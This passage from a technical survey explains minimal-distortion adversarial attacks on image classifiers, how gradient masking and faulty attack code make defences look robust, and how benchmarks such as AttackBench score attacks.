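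On the two-pixel classifier, with the change already pointing straight against the gradient and γ = 0.1, a start from ε = 0.25 goes as follows:

| ε | Margin | Prediction | Next ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.25 | B | 0.225 |
| 0.225 | −0.125 | B | 0.2025 |
| 0.2025 | −0.0125 | B | 0.182 |
| 0.182 | 0.089 | A | 0.2005 |
| 0.2005 | −0.002 | B | 0.180 |

The smallest successful budget, 0.2005, is within 0.3% of the true minimum, partly by luck. A fixed factor of 0.1 is too coarse to improve on it, because the next budgets are 0.180 and 0.198, which fail, and 0.218, which succeeds but is larger.

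Pintor and colleagues' Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) shrinks the factor over the run and extends the method to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Until the first success it sets the budget with a linear estimate,

ε = ‖δ‖_p + m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖_q

where q marks the dual norm. On the two-pixel classifier the first estimate is 1/5 for ℓ2 and 1/7 for ℓ∞, both exact. On the curved one-pixel classifier it is 0.03, short of the true 0.037, and FMN revises it at the next step. DeepFool uses the same approximation to choose where to go, whereas FMN uses it only to choose how far the input may go.

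After the first success, FMN multiplies ε by 1 − γ_k or 1 + γ_k, as DDN does, but never lets a reduced budget exceed the smallest distance found so far. The factor falls along a cosine curve over K steps:

γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ_0 − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

With the paper's settings of γ_0 = 0.05 and γ_K = 0.0001, the factor is about 0.025 halfway through the run. Late in the run, an attack that has reached a budget of 0.2005 can test one only 0.1% smaller, 0.2003, where it also succeeds.

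FMN also replaces DDN's cross-entropy loss, which can saturate, with the logit margin, which does not. It shortens the change only if it exceeds the budget, whereas DDN always rescales the change to length ε. Pintor and colleagues say this rescaling prevents an attack from exploring its surroundings under other norms, especially sparse ones. After the projection, FMN clips the pixels to [0,1]. The original image is within that range, so clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value and the change stays within the budget.

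The attack sets the length of each gradient step in the ℓ2 norm, even when it minimizes a different norm. A step of length 1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each by only 0.018, so the ℓ∞ attack needs much longer steps. Pintor and colleagues tried initial step lengths of 10 to 1,000 for ℓ∞ and 1 to 10 for the other norms.

Under ℓ0, FMN's projection keeps the ε largest changes and deletes the rest. σ-zero, a more recent attack designed only for ℓ0, replaces the count of changed values with a smooth function:

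Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack divides this sum by the number of input values, adds it to the clamped margin and follows the gradient of the total. After each step it sets all changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the attack is succeeding and lowers it when the classifier is right again, so the threshold has the same role as ε in FMN.

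The newest solver of this kind is APGD_min, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026 for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. It takes the same steps as Auto-PGD but adjusts the budget much as FMN does. Whenever the budget changes, it scales the step length by the same factor. At Auto-PGD's checkpoints it can halve the step length and return to the closest adversarial example, whereas Auto-PGD returns to the input with the best loss. An evaluator who already uses Auto-PGD can estimate distances with one run of APGD_min instead of running Auto-PGD at many budgets.

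### Walking along the boundary

The attacks described so far usually start at the original image and search for the boundary. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Wieland Brendel, Matthias Bethge and colleagues, 2019) starts from an image the classifier already assigns to another class. A binary search along the line between that image and the original finds a point near the boundary. The attack then moves along the boundary towards the original.

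At each step, the attack uses the gradient of the margin to approximate the decision boundary as flat. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the change that brings the perturbed input closest to the original, while keeping that input on the approximate boundary, its pixels valid, and the step within a set radius where the approximation should hold.

For the two-pixel classifier, let the original image be (0.1, 0.3), which has a margin of −1. The line from it to (0.5, 0.5) crosses the boundary at (0.3, 0.4), 0.224 from the original. With a radius of 0.05, the first step along the boundary reaches (0.26, 0.43), at distance 0.206 from the original, and the second reaches (0.22, 0.46), at distance 0.2.

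An attack that starts from the original input may get almost no gradient from a confident classifier. Walking along the boundary avoids this problem because two classes have almost equal scores near the boundary, so the gradient is more likely to be informative. On two MNIST models, FMN did slightly worse than the Brendel–Bethge attack under ℓ∞, and Pintor and colleagues suspect a similar cause, namely noisy gradients and flat regions around the clean images.

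The result depends on the starting image. On the classifier that predicts A only between 0.3 and 0.8, an attack that starts at 0.1 reaches the boundary at 0.3 and has no way to cross to the one at 0.8. Pintor and colleagues therefore ran it from three starting images. Solving the small optimisation problem also makes the attack slower. Under ℓ∞ on a CIFAR-10 model, it took 61 milliseconds per query, compared with 25 for FMN. Under ℓ2, the attack took only 27 milliseconds.

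### General constrained solvers

Engineers have long used general-purpose software to minimise one function subject to limits on others. Liang and colleagues point out that this software is hard to use for finding minimal-distortion attacks, because most solvers require smooth functions, which ℓ∞ distance and ReLU networks are not, and most expect the user to supply the gradients.

The PWCF method builds on PyGRANSO, a solver that needs gradients to exist only almost everywhere and computes them by backpropagation. At each iteration, the solver approximates the problem with a quadratic one, solves that to find a direction, and searches along it for a suitable step length.

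PyGRANSO slows down when there are many constraints, and the pixel range alone imposes 6,144 on a CIFAR-10 image because each value has an upper and a lower limit. Liang and colleagues combine these into one constraint. They measure how far each value lies outside [0, 1] and require the ℓ2 norm of these violations to be zero. If one value is −0.05, another is 1.02 and the rest are valid, the norm is √(0.05² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.054.

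They also rewrite two of the distances. For ℓ∞ they minimise a new variable t and require every pixel to change by at most t. Without this, each gradient would involve only the pixels with the largest change. For ℓ1 they introduce one such variable per pixel and minimise the sum, which gave a smaller distance on 17 of 18 test images.

As in the budget-constrained problem, PWCF stops when the input is nearly stationary and nearly satisfies the constraints. If the run reaches its iteration limit first, the evaluator can use the stationarity and violation values to decide whether to continue. An input that passes this test may not be the closest, since the boundary at 0.3 in the one-pixel example would also pass.

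Liang and colleagues compared PWCF's distances with FAB's on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 ImageNet-100 images. For ℓ1, PWCF's average was smaller (12.0 against 13.9 on CIFAR-10, 408 against 435 on ImageNet-100). For ℓ2, the averages differed by 2% or less, and for ℓ∞, neither attack was clearly better. PWCF was faster on average than FAB with five restarts, except for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

Its main advantage is that it accepts distances for which the other attacks have no formula. Liang and colleagues used it with ℓ1.5, ℓ8 and LPIPS. With no rival attack to compare against for the first two, they tested the results on 60 images against the budget-constrained problem. If PWCF's distances were exact, an attack with 0.8 times the distance as its budget should always fail, and one with 1.2 times the distance should always succeed:

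| Distance | Accuracy at 0.8 times the distance | Accuracy at 1.2 times the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 100% | 0% |
| ℓ1.5 | 98.33% | 13% |
| ℓ8 | 93.33% | 1% |

Under ℓ8, the smaller budget was enough to produce an adversarial example for four of the 60 images, so PWCF had overstated their minimal distortion by at least a quarter. Under ℓ1.5, the budget-constrained attack failed to find an adversarial example for 13% of the images, even though PWCF had found one well within the budget. An evaluator can run the same check with any pair of attacks.

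A general solver can also handle extra constraints. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) used Ipopt, a solver that keeps its search strictly inside the permitted region, to find out in how many directions the boundary is close to an image. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found a small adversarial change, then the smallest one they could find at right angles to the first, then one at right angles to both, and so on. They used binary search to set the relative weight of distance and cross-entropy, and explicitly required misclassification because high cross-entropy does not guarantee it.

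On the two-pixel classifier, this procedure would end after one direction, because a change at right angles to the gradient leaves the margin at 1. A linear classifier with ten classes could have at most nine such directions, ignoring the pixel limits. Paiton and colleagues followed the boundary through 50 directions, and the distance to it grew smoothly and slowly. These distances are upper bounds, like those of any attack, and Liang and colleagues list Ipopt among the solvers that require smooth functions. The results are still solid evidence that many close directions exist, because each one can be confirmed by running the classifier.

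### Settings, cost and output

The table lists what each attack requires. K is the number of classes, and "one gradient" means one forward and one backward pass.

| Attack | Distances | Main settings | Work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | ℓ2 | Range of c | One gradient or more |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Learning rate, first c, number of c values | One gradient |
| ALMA | ℓ1, ℓ2, others with a gradient | Step length, starting c and ρ | One gradient |
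| PDPGD | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Step lengths for the input and for c | One gradient and a proximal step |
| DeepFool | ℓp | Overshoot | Up to K backward passes |
| FAB | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Limit on α, overshoot, restarts | Up to K backward passes and two projections |
| DDN | ℓ2 | First ε, γ, number of steps | One gradient |
| FMN | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Step length, γ_0, number of steps | One gradient and a projection |
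| σ-zero | ℓ0 | Step length, first threshold | One gradient |
| APGD_min | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Number of steps, restarts | One gradient and a projection |
| Brendel–Bethge | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Step radius, starting images | One gradient and a small optimisation problem |
| PWCF | Any with a gradient almost everywhere | Tolerances, number of starts | One gradient or more and a quadratic problem |

An attack's settings can matter more than the choice of attack. Pintor and colleagues ran three ℓ1 attacks on an MNIST network, first with the best settings for each image and then with the same settings for all 1,000 images. FAB's median distance rose from 3.08 to 225.7, the Brendel–Bethge attack's from 5.81 to 49.8, and FMN's from 2.95 to 4.18. Part of the increase reflects less computation per image, since per-image tuning kept the best of 10 to 16 runs. But a median 70 times too large would make a fragile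 model look very robust, and an evaluator who tried only one setting would see no sign of the error.

Only the Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an adversarial example, so it can always return one if it keeps the closest it has found. The other attacks can end without one, and implementations handle this differently. In the pseudocode of *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, the Carlini–Wagner attack returns the original image, at distance zero, if every c fails. An evaluator who averages the distances without checking the predictions would then count the images that resisted the attack as the easiest to attack. Pintor and colleagues record a failure as an infinite distance and report the median, which a few infinite values do not distort.

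PWCF's tolerance causes a smaller error in the same direction. Liang and colleagues accept a total violation of up to 0.01, so a margin of 0.01 would pass on the two-pixel classifier. The attack could then return a distance of 0.198, which is below the true minimum of 0.2 and therefore not an upper bound on it.

Saving the image can also undo the attack, because minimal-distortion attacks stop so close to the boundary. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The exact solution for the two-pixel classifier, (0.38, 0.34), corresponds to levels 96.9 and 86.7, which round to 97 and 87. The rounded image has a margin of 0.006, so the classifier predicts A again. Carlini and Wagner repair such images by changing one pixel value at a time until the attack works again, which succeeded every time in their tests. Here, lowering the first pixel by one level is enough, and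 brings the margin to −0.006 and the distance to 0.201.

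## Checking that a failed attack is not a faulty one

When an attack finds no adversarial example, the classifier may be robust around that input, or the search may have gone wrong. Many published robustness claims turned out to be based on faulty searches. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from one conference and broke six completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated all thirteen of the later defences they studied.

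An adaptive attack is built with full knowledge of how a defence works. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all in 2020. The attacks were still too weak, often because researchers reused attacks that had broken earlier defences without adapting them to the new ones.

### Gradients that do not help the attacker

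Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't help an attack find them. Athalye and colleagues found it in seven of the nine defences they examined. They traced it to operations without a usable derivative, to randomness, and to very deep computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

Suppose a defence rounds both pixels of the two-pixel image to the nearest 0.1 before classifying it. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. But the input (0.3, 0.3) is still within the ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 and still has a margin of −0.4.

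Athalye and colleagues' remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. For rounding, the approximation can be the identity function, which passes the gradient (3, 4) back to the pixels unchanged. PGD then moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.3) in four steps of 0.05.

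Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000). At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, a classifier using it kept 50% accuracy under the designers' own attack and 0% under BPDA. With adversarial training added, accuracy was 80% under the designers' attack and 30% under BPDA. That 30% was lower than the accuracy of adversarial training without the encoding, presumably because the attack used in training was too weak to make the model much more robust.

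The usual remedy for random defences is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws before each step. One defence randomly switched off some of the network's units, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws per step, fixed a division by numbers close to zero, and reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget.

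The averaging has to happen at every step of the attack. Another defence blends the input with random images and averages the resulting logits. Its designers ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient through the whole blending procedure at every step, which left 43.9%, close to the same model's 42.5% without the defence.

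Averaging gradients can also help when the defence isn't random. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so the loss jumps from one plateau to another as the input changes, and the gradient describes only the current plateau. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the input. Accuracy fell from a reported 13.1% to 0% for an ordinary network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for one with adversarial training.

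A model without rounding or randomness can still mask its gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes unusually strong masking in fully differentiable models, so an evaluator can't rule out masking from the architecture alone.

### A loss that does not match the defended decision

An attack sometimes fails because it follows the correct gradient of an unsuitable loss. One of the thirteen defences trains a network to place each image's features near a fixed centre for its class, and predicts the class with the nearest centre. Its designers attacked it with cross-entropy, using the negative distances as logits. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so the loss saturated. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance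 to each wrong centre in turn, which lowered accuracy to under 0.5%.

If the defence includes a detector, the attack has to get past that too. One detector adds noise to the input and rejects it if the logits shift too much in favour of another class. PGD tends to produce inputs with abnormally high confidence, while the Carlini–Wagner attack produces inputs so close to the boundary that noise changes their class. The detector catches both. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the logits match those of an ordinary image x_t from another class, by minimising

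‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

The detector's designers claimed a 71.4% detection rate. With one source of noise, the new attack lowered that rate to 17%, and averaging the attack's loss over the noise lowered it to 0%. The designers had already tried averaging over noise, but they used PGD's usual loss, which still produced overconfident inputs.

### Too few steps, or the wrong input returned

An ensemble of diverse networks shows how far ordinary settings can mislead. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, using PGD with ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues changed one setting after another:

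| Change, added to those above it | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several more runs of that attack | 0% |

An attack can also find an adversarial example and then move away from it. On the curved one-pixel classifier with margin 50(x − 0.4)² − 0.2, PGD started at 0.5 with a step of 0.15 alternates between 0.35, which the classifier gets wrong, and 0.5, which it gets right. An implementation that returns the last input reports success after 99 steps and failure after 100.

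In 2022, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks) returned the last input even when an earlier one had succeeded, so a successful attack can be recorded as a failure.

### Tests that expose a faulty attack

Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of masked gradients. With two more checks, for the number of steps and the course of the loss, they give an evaluator these tests:

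| A sound attack should | If it does not, suspect |
|---|---|
| Succeed on every image with an unlimited budget | Any of the faults above |
| Succeed more often as the budget grows | Masked gradients, or steps that do not grow with the budget |
| Succeed at least as often with more steps | Steps too long, or the last input returned |
| Beat a single-step attack | Steps too short, or a poor local minimum |
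| Beat random search and other gradient-free attacks | Masked gradients |
| Lower its loss along the run | Noisy gradients, or steps too long |

The most decisive test is to give the attack an unlimited budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, including one that the model already assigns to another class. An adversarial example therefore exists, and an attack that fails to find one must be faulty.

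Random search shows that plain PGD fails against the rounding defence because the attack is faulty. About one in twenty random points within the budget of 0.2 has a negative margin, yet plain PGD never leaves its starting point. For a real image, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 random points or more. If any of them succeeds where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack needs fixing.

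The other tests need more judgement. A longer run of Auto-PGD follows a different schedule of step sizes, so it may miss a few images that a shorter run broke. Square Attack also beat Auto-PGD by about two points on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, which resists attacks well. When the gap is this small, the evaluator only needs to add the better attack's successes to the total, but a large gap means that the gradient attack has failed.

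Another check is whether the claimed robustness is possible at all. One paper reported that its defence kept over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits after changes to 55 pixels, although earlier work had shown that changing 25 is enough to make people read a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues fooled the defended model by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model.

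### One defence from 57% to under 5%

For example, one defence based on error-correcting codes gives each class a codeword of zeros and ones and trains a separate network to predict each digit. It then predicts the class whose codeword best matches the networks' outputs. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

The designers' own robustness curve still showed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. A budget of that size lets an attacker turn every image the same grey, so with ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy can't be above 10%. Most of the reported accuracy at that budget therefore came from the attack's failure. The designers had noticed that accuracy fell steeply as the budget grew, and took this as evidence against gradient masking.

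Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. Each network ended in a sigmoid, which maps a raw score to a value between 0 and 1. The program then took a logarithm, applied a softmax, and took another logarithm for the cross-entropy. This chain is numerically unstable. For example, the sigmoid of 20 is about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. The sigmoid's derivative is s(1 − s), where s is its output, so the computed gradient is zero.

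They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm from the attacked model and replaced cross-entropy with the logit margin, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then ran PGD against each of the nine wrong classes, five times per class from different random points, and counted an attack as successful if it succeeded at any step. This took up to 4,500 gradient steps per image and reduced accuracy to under 5%. Most of the total drop came from correcting the loss, and the last 15 points or so came from the more thorough search.

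### Automatic indicators

Pintor and colleagues turned such checks into six indicators that a program can compute:

- **Unavailable gradients:** the input gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error.
- **Unstable predictions:** the loss changes by 10% or more, on average, over 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001.
- **Silent success:** the last input is not adversarial, but an earlier one was.
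- **Incomplete optimisation:** the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss.
- **Transfer failure:** the attack fools the substitute model it was run on, but not the defended one.
- **Unconstrained failure:** the attack fails even with an unlimited budget.

The evaluator checks the gradients and the stability of the loss on about ten images before attacking, because a fault in either would waste the whole run. The evaluator does the next three checks after the attack. If the attack still fails and none of these checks reveals a problem, the evaluator tries it with an unlimited perturbation budget on another small sample.

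Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defences whose original evaluations had gone wrong or might have. Each figure is the robust accuracy on 100 images:

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Corrected attack | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% | Zero gradients |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% | Noisy gradients |
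| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% | Noisy gradients |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Ten steps |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% | Steps shrank with the gradient |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% | Attack on the undefended model |
| Extra class for suspected attacks | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% | Too few steps, and runs stuck in the extra class |

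An evaluator who ran Auto-PGD with only one loss, whether cross-entropy or DLR, would have greatly overestimated the robustness of one of the defenses. The distilled network kept 99% accuracy under attack with cross-entropy, although DLR broke it completely, and the detector kept 68% with DLR, although cross-entropy almost broke it. The corrected attack on k-winners-take-all still triggered two indicators. These warnings were correct, because Tramèr and colleagues had reduced accuracy to 0.16% or less by averaging ten times as many gradients.

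The indicators can also raise false alarms. The stability check divides each change in the loss by the loss itself, so if the loss is a margin, the check wrongly reports instability near the boundary, where the margin is close to zero. The two-pixel classifier is perfectly smooth, and a shift of 0.001 changes its margin by at most 0.005. That is 0.5% of the margin at x₀, but five times a margin of 0.001.

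Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six recent robust models and called all six evaluations unreliable, because attacks with an unlimited budget failed on two to ten of ten images. That conclusion seems too strong. The failures show that the attack can get stuck, but not that it missed adversarial examples within the actual budget of 8/255. *Measuring the False Sense of Security (2022)* objects more generally that most tests for gradient masking give only a yes or no, and proposes measuring how much masking there is.

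### How the signs differ between the two problems

A faulty budget-constrained attack produces a robust accuracy that is too high and a robustness curve that levels off instead of falling to zero. A faulty minimal-distortion attack returns distances that are too large, or no adversarial example at all. The minimal-distortion problem sets no budget, so every run includes the unlimited-budget test. Any image that the model assigns to another class is a valid solution, however distant, so if the attack returns nothing, the attack is faulty.

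Tramèr and colleagues recognised a faulty evaluation of a speech-recognition defence this way. The defence compares the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. Its designers' attack did not always succeed, even though they set no limit on the distortion. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues always succeeded, with a median ℓ∞ change of 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels. Attacking the undefended system took a change of 41, so the defence added very little protection.

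Distances that are merely too large are harder to notice. An evaluator can compare each one with the distance of any adversarial example found another way, even by FGSM with a search over budgets, and should keep the smaller. The choice of summary statistic also affects whether a fault is visible. In Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ1 within 2,000 queries. Counting failures as infinite distances makes the median infinite and the fault obvious, whereas a median over the successes alone would hide it.

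### Errors in attack libraries

While building AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues found errors and inconsistencies in published attack code:

| Code | Problem |
|---|---|
| Brendel–Bethge, original version | Crashes unless every starting image is misclassified |
| DeepFool in Torchattacks | Crashes if a label equals the number of classes |
| FMN for ℓ0 in Foolbox | Crashes during the projection |
| Budget-constrained attacks outside AdvLib | Cannot use a different ε for each image |
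| Auto-PGD in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Uses five random starts by default, not one, and runs out of queries before trying smaller budgets |
| Some versions of FAB and Carlini–Wagner | Use two backward passes per step where one would do |
| Auto-PGD, original version and AdvLib | Use different default losses |

The crashes do less harm than the other problems because nobody mistakes a crash for robustness. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) stress in *Evaluating the Evaluators* how much a small difference in code can matter. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD's score for closeness to the best known attack was 90.9% with the original code and 26% with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version.

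A linear classifier is a good first test of any attack library because its minimal distortion has an exact formula. On the two-pixel classifier, an attack should return about 0.143 for ℓ∞, 0.2 for ℓ2 and 0.25 for ℓ1. The evaluator should also recompute the prediction, the distance and the pixel range outside the attack code, since an error can make an attack look too strong as well as too weak.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) corrects an earlier version of the same report, in which a bug made the perturbations ten times larger than the budget allowed. The defence combines a network's internal representations of an image at several noisy resolutions. With the bug fixed, the adaptive attack still lowered robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

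### Recent revisions

Robustness claims have continued to fail for the same reasons. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the apparent robustness of SABRE, a defence accepted at a leading security conference, to a bug in its evaluation code. Correcting one line lowered robust accuracy to 0%. The designers revised the defence three times, and each time Carlini broke it by changing one line or less, the last time by adding a minus sign to a setting of the attack.

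*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks trained to read marks on ballots. The zeros were an unintended result of the networks being so confident that their output probabilities rounded to exactly 0 and 1. A modified DLR loss avoided the problem. On another network in the study, Auto-PGD's success rate did not rise steadily with the budget, which is one of the warning signs above.

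*Auto-ART (2026)*, a literature review combined with a testing tool, describes two further revisions. First, some evaluations overestimated the robustness of TRADES, a common method of adversarial training, because certain training settings masked the gradients. The second concerns defences that clean the input with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying it. The code for these defences computed incorrect gradients through the generator, and a tool called DiffBreak now supplies correct ones.

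Researchers have made the same mistake when testing privacy defences against model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct a model's training images. They had been using fixed attacks with fixed settings. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that, with simple adaptive changes, the attacks recovered substantially more information from the defended models.

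Some defences hold up better than others under adaptive attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One mostly masked its gradients and was vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Another, which reconstructs more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy. But at a budget of 16/255, gradients from a substitute network sometimes produced stronger attacks than the defence's own gradients, so the white-box result alone would overstate robustness at that budget.

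## Comparing attacks and reporting robustness

A budget-constrained attack returns a success or failure for each image, while a minimal-distortion attack returns a distance. To compare them, evaluators usually convert both results into a robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget ε. They can compute the curve directly from the distances, because an image counts as robust at ε if the attack found no adversarial example within that distance.

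### Reading a robustness curve

Suppose two models classify the same five images correctly and have these minimal distortions:

| | Minimal distortions | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.65 | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 100% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 60% | 60% | 0.66 |

Model 1 is more robust at a budget of ε = 0.25, but the two curves meet at 60% when ε reaches 0.4, and Model 1 is less robust at 0.5 and 0.65. An evaluator who tests at only one budget would miss this reversal.

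The area under the curve reduces it to a single number. Each correctly classified image adds 1/N to the height of the curve until ε reaches its distance d_i, so for N images the area up to a limit ε₀ is

Area = (1/N) Σ_i min(d_i, ε₀)

An image that the model already misclassifies has distance zero and adds nothing to the area. If ε₀ is at least as large as every distance, the area equals the average distance, which is 0.50 for Model 1 and 0.66 for Model 2. When several attacks are run against one model, the attack with the smallest area has found the closest adversarial examples on average.

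### Getting a distance from a budget-constrained attack

The evaluator places a budget-constrained attack on this scale by searching over ε. In AttackBench (AAAI 2025), Cinà and colleagues allow ten runs per image for this search. The first run uses a budget of 1/255 for ℓ∞ or 1 for ℓ2. They double the budget if the attack fails and halve it if the attack succeeds, until they have one budget that fails and one that succeeds. The remaining runs repeatedly halve the gap between the two.

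On the two-pixel classifier, whose minimal ℓ∞ distortion is 1/7 ≈ 0.143, an exact attack would fail at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels out of 255 and succeed at 64. The three remaining runs succeed at 48 and 40 and fail at 36, so the search returns 40/255 ≈ 0.157, which is 10% too large even with an exact attack. For an image with a minimal distortion of 5.5/255, the first four runs find the two limits, and the other six locate the minimal distortion to within 0.1/255. The search is therefore least precise for images whose minimal distortion is far from the starting budget.

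AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. A minimal-distortion attack that uses one of each per step gets 1,000 steps in a single run. A budget-constrained attack must split the same 2,000 queries across ten runs, which leaves about 100 steps for each.

The benchmark enforces the limit of 2,000 queries without changing the attack's code. It wraps the model in a counter, and once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish but gets no more information about the model. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example the attack reached at any step. This is fair to the algorithms, but it hides a flaw in implementations that return the last input instead of the best one, so someone who uses the same library without the wrapper may get worse results than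 those in the benchmark.

### Scoring an attack against the pool

For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found. These distances define the best known curve, with area A\*. Let ε₀ be the budget at which that curve reaches zero, ρ the model's accuracy without an attack, and A the area under one attack's own curve up to ε₀. The attack's optimality is

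Optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A\*)

An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero. The term ρε₀ is the area that would remain if the attack had no effect. Raw areas are not comparable between models with different ordinary accuracy, as Cinà and colleagues explain in their follow-up paper, but including this term makes the scores comparable. The final score is the average over all tested models.

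The percentage does not measure how far the distances are from the best ones, so an attack can score 99% with errors well above 1% on most images. Suppose an attack on Model 1 returns distances that are all 10% too large. Its area up to 0.7 is 0.536 instead of 0.5, and its score is 0.164/0.2 = 82%. If the fifth image had a minimal distortion of 7 instead of 0.7, the same 10% errors would give a score of 99.3%, because one very robust image makes the scale ten times longer.

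A high score also does not show how close an attack comes to the true minimal distortion d\*, since the formula compares the attack only with the rest of the pool. If the pool contained a single attack, that attack would score 100% however weak it was. Suppose the best distances known for Model 1 are the ones in the table, but the true minimal distortions are half as large. An attack that returns the table's distances would score 100% against the pool, but 10% if scored against the true minimal distortions.

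### What AttackBench found

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original code of the attacks' inventors. They ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 models and a selection on four ImageNet models. These are the highest scores on CIFAR-10:

| Distance | Implementations | Highest optimality | Next highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 6 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
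| ℓ1 | 21 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 90.9% |
| ℓ2 | 42 | DDN and Auto-PGD, 92.9% each | Targeted Auto-PGD, 92.2% |
| ℓ∞ | 33 | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | Untargeted Auto-PGD, 97.5% |

DDN was designed to minimise distance and Auto-PGD to work within a fixed budget, so their tie in ℓ2 shows that either kind of attack can be good at finding small distances. In ℓ∞, the fixed-budget attack scores higher. Scores in different rows are not comparable because each row has its own pool of attacks. σ-zero was compared with only five other implementations, and adding a stronger ℓ0 attack to the pool would lower its score.

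On ImageNet, σ-zero kept its lead in ℓ0, DDN in ℓ2 and targeted Auto-PGD in ℓ∞. In ℓ1, Auto-PGD overtook PDPGD by 98.0% to 97.3%, but took about three times as long. Batching may account for much of that extra time. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD took 712 seconds and PDPGD 285 with batches of 128 images, but 10.0 and 12.4 seconds with one image at a time. The search over budgets requires a separate ε for each image, which most libraries cannot set within a batch.

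The search also changes how older attacks compare. In the original DeepFool experiments, FGSM had to use one ε for all images and needed changes about five times as large as DeepFool's. With a separate search for each image, FGSM scored 62.9% in ℓ∞, while Foolbox's version of DeepFool scored 46.8%. FGSM is still a weak attack, but a large part of its earlier disadvantage came from how researchers measured it.

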